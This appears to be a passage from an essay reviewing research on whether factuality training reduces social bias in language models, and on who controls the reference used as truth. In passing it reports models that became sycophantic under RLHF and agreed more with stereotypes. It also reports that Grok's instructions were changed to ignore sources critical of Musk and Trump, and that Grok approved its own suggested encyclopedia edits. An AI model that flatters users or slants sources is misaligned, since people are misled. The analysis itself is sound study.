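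### Training on true and false statements

A direct test would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one gets a factuality reward, and then compare their social bias. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. Kumar and colleagues changed several things at once in their study of knowledge graphs, and Tan and colleagues tested safety by checking for offensive text, which would have missed most stereotypes.

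Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, did train models only to prefer truth, but then measured their politics. They worked with reward models, the networks that score answers in RLHF, and trained them to score true statements above false ones. The statements came from four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions
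- FEVER, which contains claims about people, places and other things from Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of science questions
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had written

For each dataset, the researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, five times each. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic for each pair, and was instructed to keep the two similar in style and length.

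In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. Three public reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, so truth training isn't the only way to get this result.

Fulay and colleagues examined political content in the training data as a possible cause of the lean. It made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, including 35 examples about climate change in SciQ. They removed the political examples before training, and the lean still appeared.

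Style was another possible explanation. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a model that learned to give false statements lower scores would also give right-leaning ones lower scores. To test this, they trained a much simpler model that used only sequences of up to three words. It leaned the same way on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may well explain the result for that dataset, but it showed no such pattern on the other three datasets.

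It is also possible that the left-leaning statements were more accurate on some topics. This would be easiest to see on climate change, where the science is well established, but the truth-trained models' lean on that topic didn't differ significantly from the regression's baseline. The lean was strongest on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values, and right-leaning statements did better on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues think the models may have learned during pretraining which issues are politically charged. They also warn that GPT-3.5 may have introduced its own biases when it wrote the statements.

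The experiments didn't include a control that might have narrowed down the cause of the lean, such as a reward model trained on the same pairs with the true and false labels shuffled. Without one, the lean might come from truth or from something else about the training. The experiments also leave open whether other objectives would produce a stronger or weaker lean.

Political lean is also different from social bias. The topic closest to social bias was LGBTQ+ rights, on which the models leaned slightly further left than the baseline. But a model that prefers a left-leaning sentence about gay rights could still treat a gay applicant unfairly. The study does show that training on uncontroversial facts can change how a model scores statements on quite different and much more contested subjects.

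### When truthfulness and stereotyping both got worse

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured truthfulness and stereotyping in the same models, but trained them for general helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned three Pythia models and Llama 7B on responses that people had preferred, then trained them further with either DPO or PPO (proximal policy optimization, the standard algorithm for RLHF with a reward model). The training set had about 100,000 pairs of responses.

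| Measure | Average change after training |
|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | up 150% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | down 25% |
| Recognising immoral actions | up 31% |
| Revealing private information | up 12% |
| Toxic language | no clear change |

The stereotype test scored a model by the share of 1,152 statements, such as "Black people are drug addicts", that it agreed with. The score rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8. Most of the increase came from the fine-tuning stage, which also caused most of the damage when Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the factuality methods.

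Stereotyping rose as truthfulness fell, but Li and colleagues suggest that stereotyping rose because the models had become sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user. The improvement in ethics also fits this explanation better than it fits real moral progress. The ethics test described 983 actions and asked whether each was against human morality, and the right answer was always yes. A model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score on ethics and the worst possible score on stereotypes. TruthfulQA was multiple choice, so sycophancy doesn't obviously explain the fall in truthfulness. The two changes may therefore have separate causes, and the study gives little reason to expect that raising truthfulness would lower stereotyping.

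### Differences that are real

Some bias tests would penalise a truthful model. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups the same. A model that ignored all group differences would do well on those 32 but get facts wrong. For example, the paper reports that Claude wrongly described the military's fitness requirements as the same for men and women.

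They built eight tests of 2,000 questions each. The right answer depends on the group in only half of the questions. Four of the tests are about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation, or when American law allows different treatment. For instance, a shop that bans headgear may reject an applicant for wearing a baseball cap, but normally has to accommodate a hijab. The other four depend on values. One is about who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

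Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 where they don't. It gets two scores:

difference awareness = 600 / 1,000 = 0.60

contextual awareness = 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75

A model that guesses at random would score about a third on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B were nearly perfect on the older benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on either measure. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

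Wang and colleagues then tried four existing debiasing prompts on three of the larger models. One tells the model that it is illegal to take protected characteristics into account. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. It fell more on the tests about values, but it also fell on questions of fact. After the prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither men nor women were. The exception was a test about asylum, perhaps because the prompts made models choose one persecuted group where they had previously chosen neither.

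On such questions, a truth objective and ordinary debiasing would push a model toward opposite answers. Truth training should help with the factual half of these tests, but it can't settle the questions about values. Wang and colleagues also suggest giving models retrieved documents to help with the factual half. Prompting models to notice differences doesn't solve the problem either, because it raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. All these experiments relied on prompts and used models from late 2024, so training might achieve a better balance.

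### Editing stereotypes while keeping facts

Debiasing could perhaps avoid this conflict if it removed stereotypes one at a time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing*, tried to do so without damaging true beliefs, such as that mothers and not fathers give birth. They expanded the work later that year in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*. (They are not the Chens behind FactGRPO and the binary reward.)

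Their method represents each stereotype as a triple, such as (mom, is more likely to, take care of the child). It looks for the layer that contributes most to the stereotyped prediction and attaches a small network to it, with only about 1% as many parameters as the model itself. Training changes nothing but this network, and minimises

L = |P(k) − P(k′)| + αK₁ + βK₂

P(k) is the probability of the stereotype, and P(k′) is the probability of its counterpart, such as the same sentence about dad. K₁ and K₂ are KL penalties. K₁ discourages changes to the model's other predictions for the same prompt, and K₂ discourages changes to its predictions for simple prompts about the group, such as "Mom is".

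The results below are for gender. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers the stereotyped version of a sentence, and Chen and colleagues treat 50 as ideal. INLP is an older debiasing method that removes gender information from a model's vectors, and MEMIT is a general method for editing facts.

| Model and method | Stereotype score | Facts retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
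| BERT, original | 60.3 | 100 |
| BERT, INLP | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| BERT, MEMIT | 59.6 | 93.8 |
| BERT, new method | 51.2 | 95.8 |
| GPT-2, original | 62.7 | 100 |
| GPT-2, new method | 54.9 | 82.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 66.3 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B, new method | 55.7 | 78.6 |

In BERT, the new method removed more of the stereotyping than the other methods and preserved nearly all the facts. BERT's average score on a set of general language tests fell only from 79.2 to 78.0. The trade-off was worse in Llama 2, where more than a fifth of the facts changed.

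A fact counts as "retained" if the model's prediction stayed the same after the edit, even if that prediction was wrong. The test also seems to have been small. Nearly all of BERT's retention scores for gender are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that the test used about 48 facts and that 46 of them were retained under the new method.

A larger problem for the truth proposal is that its loss is lowest when the stereotype and its counterpart are equally likely. If the pair were "the nurse is a woman" and "the nurse is a man", training would push the probability of the first from 95% past the true share of 85% and towards 50%, so the model would go from overstating the share of nurses who are women to understating it. The method protects the facts on one list and assumes that equality is correct for everything on the other, so someone has to decide in advance which list each association belongs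 on. A version that aimed for measured proportions would be easy to write, but it would leave the accurate associations in place.

### Associations and decisions

Lower scores on a test of associations may not lead to fairer treatment. In 2021 Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two in hundreds of models and found no reliable correlation. Some tests are also badly made. Yun and colleagues mention one benchmark in which the supposed stereotype is an exchange student who becomes a star of art and drama shows, and the opposite is one who becomes a football star.

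In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) used Chilean surnames to test the link between associations and decisions. Earlier research on more than 4 million residents of Santiago found that some surnames cluster in rich neighbourhoods. Associating these names with high status is therefore broadly accurate, so a truth objective should not remove the association.

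In the first task, eight recent models divided 100 points between higher- and lower-status universities and schools for each surname. Every model gave the higher-status institutions more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The gap ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano (not statistically significant) to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Rare surnames with no link to status didn't get the same advantage, so the models weren't just reacting to rarity.

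The models then assessed invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared several times, with the same qualifications but a different name each time. In five of the eight models, the effect of an elite surname was demonstrably tiny, within a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the other three were less certain, but none showed a large advantage. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, but surnames had almost no effect on its decisions.

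This is encouraging because it suggests a model can learn an accurate generalisation about a group without applying it to individuals. But the candidates' merits were clear from the evidence provided, so their surnames were unlikely to have much effect. Abdullah X cites other audits in which names changed models' decisions about hiring and pay.

The correlation is also very uncertain. It was 0.20 across the eight models, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The decision effects were so close to zero that there was little variation for the associations to predict. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07. The study therefore gives good reason to test decisions directly, but it doesn't prove that associations never affect them.

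### Reasoning before answering

Bias scores can also change without any change to what a model has learned. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) compared models that answered immediately with models that reasoned first. It used a word test based on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure automatic associations in people. In one version, the model assigns either "Ben" or "Julia" to each word in a list about careers and family. A model that always pairs Ben with careers and Julia with family scores 1, one that always does the reverse scores −1, and one with no preference scores 0.

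| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

These are averages over 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Reasoning reduced the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models by more than two-thirds but made no significant difference to the others. The OpenAI comparison is between two different models, so some of that change may not be due to reasoning. Llama had no built-in reasoning, so Apsel and Jones prompted it to think step by step.

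Reasoning might have helped by making models rely less on which words occur together. To check, Apsel and Jones tested words like "cause", which is neutral in meaning but often appears near words for bad things, such as "damage" and "illness". Reasoning didn't reduce these associations. It seems to have affected only social associations, perhaps because post-training had taught some of the models which associations are unacceptable. According to Hofmann and colleagues, this kind of learning leaves prejudice about dialect intact.

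No fact determines whether the word "salary" belongs with Ben or Julia, so a truth objective would have no correct answer to reward.

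## Who decides what counts as true

Any method that rewards factual accuracy needs a reference to check the model's claims against, such as a dictionary, a knowledge graph, an encyclopedia or a page of search results. One objection is that this only changes whom the model depends on. Next-token prediction makes its answers depend on everyone who writes, roughly in proportion to how much they write, while a factuality objective makes them depend much more on whoever supplies the reference.

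The bat example shows how much influence the weighting gives to the reference. A weight of 6 raised the probability of the truth from 0.30 to 0.90. If 70 of the 100 texts on another subject were right and the reference was wrong, the same weight would lower that probability from 0.70 to 0.10. One careless or dishonest editor can change a reference, whereas changing what most web pages say takes a great many people.

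### Four kinds of claim

How much this matters depends on the claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Effect of a fact-aware loss |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Bats can see | Raises the true answer above the popular one |
| Fact that changes | India has the largest population of any country | Helps while the reference is current, then holds the model to an old answer |
| Disputed empirical claim | Raising the minimum wage costs jobs | Makes the model confident of whichever answer the reference gives |
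| Value judgement | The death penalty is unjust | Teaches the opinion of whoever wrote the reference |

India overtook China as the world's most populous country only in 2023, so decades of earlier text give the answer as China. Training on a current reference would correct the model faster than waiting for new writing to accumulate, but training on a reference from 2020 would reinforce the outdated answer. Attaching a date to the claim solves most of this problem, because "China had the largest population in 2020" stays true.

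The mathematics is the same for the last two rows as for the first. If writers divide evenly on the death penalty and the reference answer is that it is unjust, a weight of 6 raises the probability of that answer from 0.50 to 0.93, just as it would for a fact about bats. Somebody therefore has to sort the claims before training starts, and people also disagree about how to sort them. Climate scientists regard human-caused warming as settled, while some politicians call it disputed, and the model's answers would depend on which group drew up the list.

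### Wikipedia or web search

Even for plain biographical facts, the choice of reference can change which method looks best. In their reproduction of five factuality methods, Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies first against web search results and then against passages from the person's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. With the switch to Wikipedia, the untrained model's supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5, and its precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Precision fell by about twenty points for all the methods that gave long answers.

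The choice of reference also changed the ranking. The models trained with FactGRPO and FLAME were both slightly less precise than the untrained model when judged by web search, but more precise when judged by Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's advantage was statistically significant. A team that used only one reference could have reported either result in good faith, depending on which it chose.

Most of the drop probably reflects what Wikipedia leaves out. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, and the scoring treats a claim the evidence doesn't mention the same as one it contradicts. Wikipedia was also no more reliable, despite being the stricter reference. Among the hand-checked claims on which the two researchers agreed, they confirmed 76% of those the automatic checker had accepted using Wikipedia, compared with 97% of those it had accepted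 using web search.

If the Wikipedia check were used as a training reward, it would penalise true details most often in biographies of people with short articles or none. Gaps in Wikipedia's coverage of women suggest that some of those people would be women.

### An order to seek the truth

The American government has tried to require truthful models without choosing a reference. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles.

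The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis. They must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract for noncompliance, the vendor must pay to remove the model.

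The order gives three quite different examples of models that put ideology before accuracy. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers and Vikings, when it made pictures of them. This is a factual error that a reference could correct. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, which is unequal treatment. The third produced an answer saying that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. That is a value judgement, so no reference contains the right answer.

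The order also takes a position on disputed questions. It names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts the truth, and defines it to include incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. How common these things are, and how much they affect people's lives, are partly empirical questions that researchers study and debate. A defender of the order could reply that it restricts what developers deliberately build into a model and doesn't stop the model from reporting the research. But a developer who wanted to keep a federal contract might well have the model say less, to be safe.

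The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, issued guidance on 11 December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turns the principles mainly into paperwork. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, resources for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency can also ask for more, including:

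- what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects factuality
- how the model's standing instructions deal with information that is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
- whether the product can cite its sources

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying the guidance, which describes the principles as something agencies must enforce. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

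Neither document says how to establish that an answer is true. OMB sets no benchmark and names no authority, so in practice vendors choose their own tests and agency staff decide whether the results are good enough. This avoids an official list of truths, but vendors have to guess what officials will object to. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants to censor their chatbots* (2025) compares the order to China's state-driven approach. The comparison has limits, because the order covers only what the government buys and says that the government should hesitate to regulate private models.

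### A plan to rewrite the corpus

On 20 June 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, announced a plan to change the training text itself. Grok's next version would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. Musk complained that any model trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage" (Ngo, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite human knowledge*, 2025). He also asked users to contribute "divisive facts", which Business Today (2025) explained as statements that are politically incorrect but, in Musk's view, true.

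At a conference that September, Musk said that Grok reads a source such as a Wikipedia page, works out what is true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrites the page accordingly (Fortune, 2025). He said the same would apply to books, PDFs and websites, according to TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*.

This is a much more ambitious version of the rewriting that Tan and colleagues used for safety. One danger is that a single model rewriting everything is likely to make consistent errors, which are the kind that Krestnikov's small models learned.

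Musk also had a personal interest in some of the answers. According to The Decoder, an xAI employee changed Grok's standing instructions in February 2025 so that it would ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and said that nobody had authorised it.

It is unclear whether xAI has retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus, but on 27 October 2025 it launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia with about 885,000 articles. Espinosa Wang recounts in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA* (2026) that, according to Musk, Grok made the first articles by processing a million of Wikipedia's most popular entries and adding other public information. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit, and xAI has published no rules for reviewing the suggestions. Columbia Journalism Review reported on a Tow Center analysis, which found that Grok had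 come to supply more than three-quarters of the suggestions itself and was also approving them.

Grokipedia's updates then stopped, and Lawfare found no article that had changed after 24 April 2026 when it reported more than three months later. Монахова reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that Grok has since started checking articles again, beginning with pages such as those on Barack Obama and Musk. A factuality reward that relied on Grokipedia during the gap would have penalised a model for knowing about events in those months.

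### Testing the new encyclopedia

Researchers who compare Grokipedia with Wikipedia also need a standard to judge them by. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia cited twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but that a smaller share were reliable. Grokipedia cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. These counts are tiny for an encyclopedia of that size. The reliability ratings came partly from Wikipedia's editors, so anyone who distrusts Wikipedia could reject them, though few people would defend Stormfront as a reference.

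In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) tried to reduce their dependence on any one judge. They took 1,394 politicians who had served in government and had an article in both encyclopedias. Four language models from different companies, including Grok, rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour. Experts had already scored the politicians' parties on nine measures of ideology, so the researchers didn't have to ask a language model which politicians were right-wing.

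The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased and 29.7% of the Wikipedia ones. All four models found more bias in Grokipedia, although the difference was smallest for Grok, the model that wrote it. Grokipedia favoured politicians on the economic right and was more critical of socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia favoured.

The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's own policy does, which might have tilted the result. Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, and 86% of the ratings stayed the same. The disagreement among the judges is a larger worry. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. The four judges agreed on which encyclopedia was more biased but not on how common bias was. The study measured slant, and an article can be slanted without containing a false statement.

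### Ways to depend less on one authority

One reply to the objection is to use several sources. This works best when they are independent, and often they aren't. If Grokipedia and Wikipedia agree, Grok may have kept Wikipedia's sentence. Chatbots can also repeat Grokipedia's errors. The Guardian found that GPT-5.2 drew on Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, and that some of the details it took about the historian Richard Evans were false (Muntinga, *Guardian research*, 2026). A reward that checks claims against web search could accept such a mistake because several sites or chatbots had repeated it.

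Someone also has to decide how to combine the sources. In the biography test, web search supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported, so combining the two would not avoid the choice between them. Requiring support from both would give almost the same scores as Wikipedia alone, and accepting support from either would give almost the same scores as web search alone.

Another reply is to build uncertainty into the reference by using a probability as the loss's target, as with the labour statistics for nurses. Suppose 80% of texts say that raising the minimum wage costs jobs, and a fair reading of the research puts the chance at 50%. With a weight of 6, the model's probability would be 0.54, leaving it unsure, as it should be. Someone still has to choose the 50%, and economists on either side would want a different number. A simpler version would add a third verdict, "can't tell", to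 the usual two. The researchers who checked claims by hand in the reproduction study had that option, but the automatic checker didn't.

A model can avoid choosing a number by attributing a claim to its source. "This study found that a higher minimum wage reduced teenage employment" can be checked even when the underlying question is open, and so can a sentence about what a religion teaches on the death penalty. Attribution works well for open empirical questions and moral questions, but badly for settled facts. A model that answered "some people say that bats are blind, while zoologists disagree" would report the disagreement accurately without telling the user that bats can see. The choice of whom to quote can also be slanted.

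The most cautious answer is to apply the objective only to facts that anyone could check, such as birthdays and capital cities, and leave everything else to ordinary training. This avoids most of the political dispute over the choice of reference. It also gives up much of what Resnik hoped for, because few prejudices are mistakes about facts of this kind. And it doesn't guarantee neutrality on other subjects, since reward models trained on uncontroversial facts still gave higher scores to left-leaning statements.

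### No neutral standpoint

Some critics would say that these repairs don't address the real problem, which is that no standpoint is neutral. Whoever compiles a reference decides which facts to record, which words to use and which sources to believe, and calling the result "the facts" hides those decisions. The history of encyclopedias offers some support for this view. The Great Soviet Encyclopedia, which began to appear in 1926, set out to show the superiority of socialist culture. According to Prospect, its successor now supplies material for Ruwiki, a pro-Russian version of Wikipedia. Wikipedia has no such official mission, but the four judges still found that it favoured one group of politicians.

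This view is right that references are biased in what they select and emphasise, but it doesn't follow that they are all equally wrong about everything. How well a bat sees doesn't depend on the politics of the person testing it. People who reject the idea of neutral knowledge still expect a train timetable to be correct. Observed usage is biased too, because it favours whoever writes the most. If bias were enough to rule out training on facts, it would also rule out next-token prediction.
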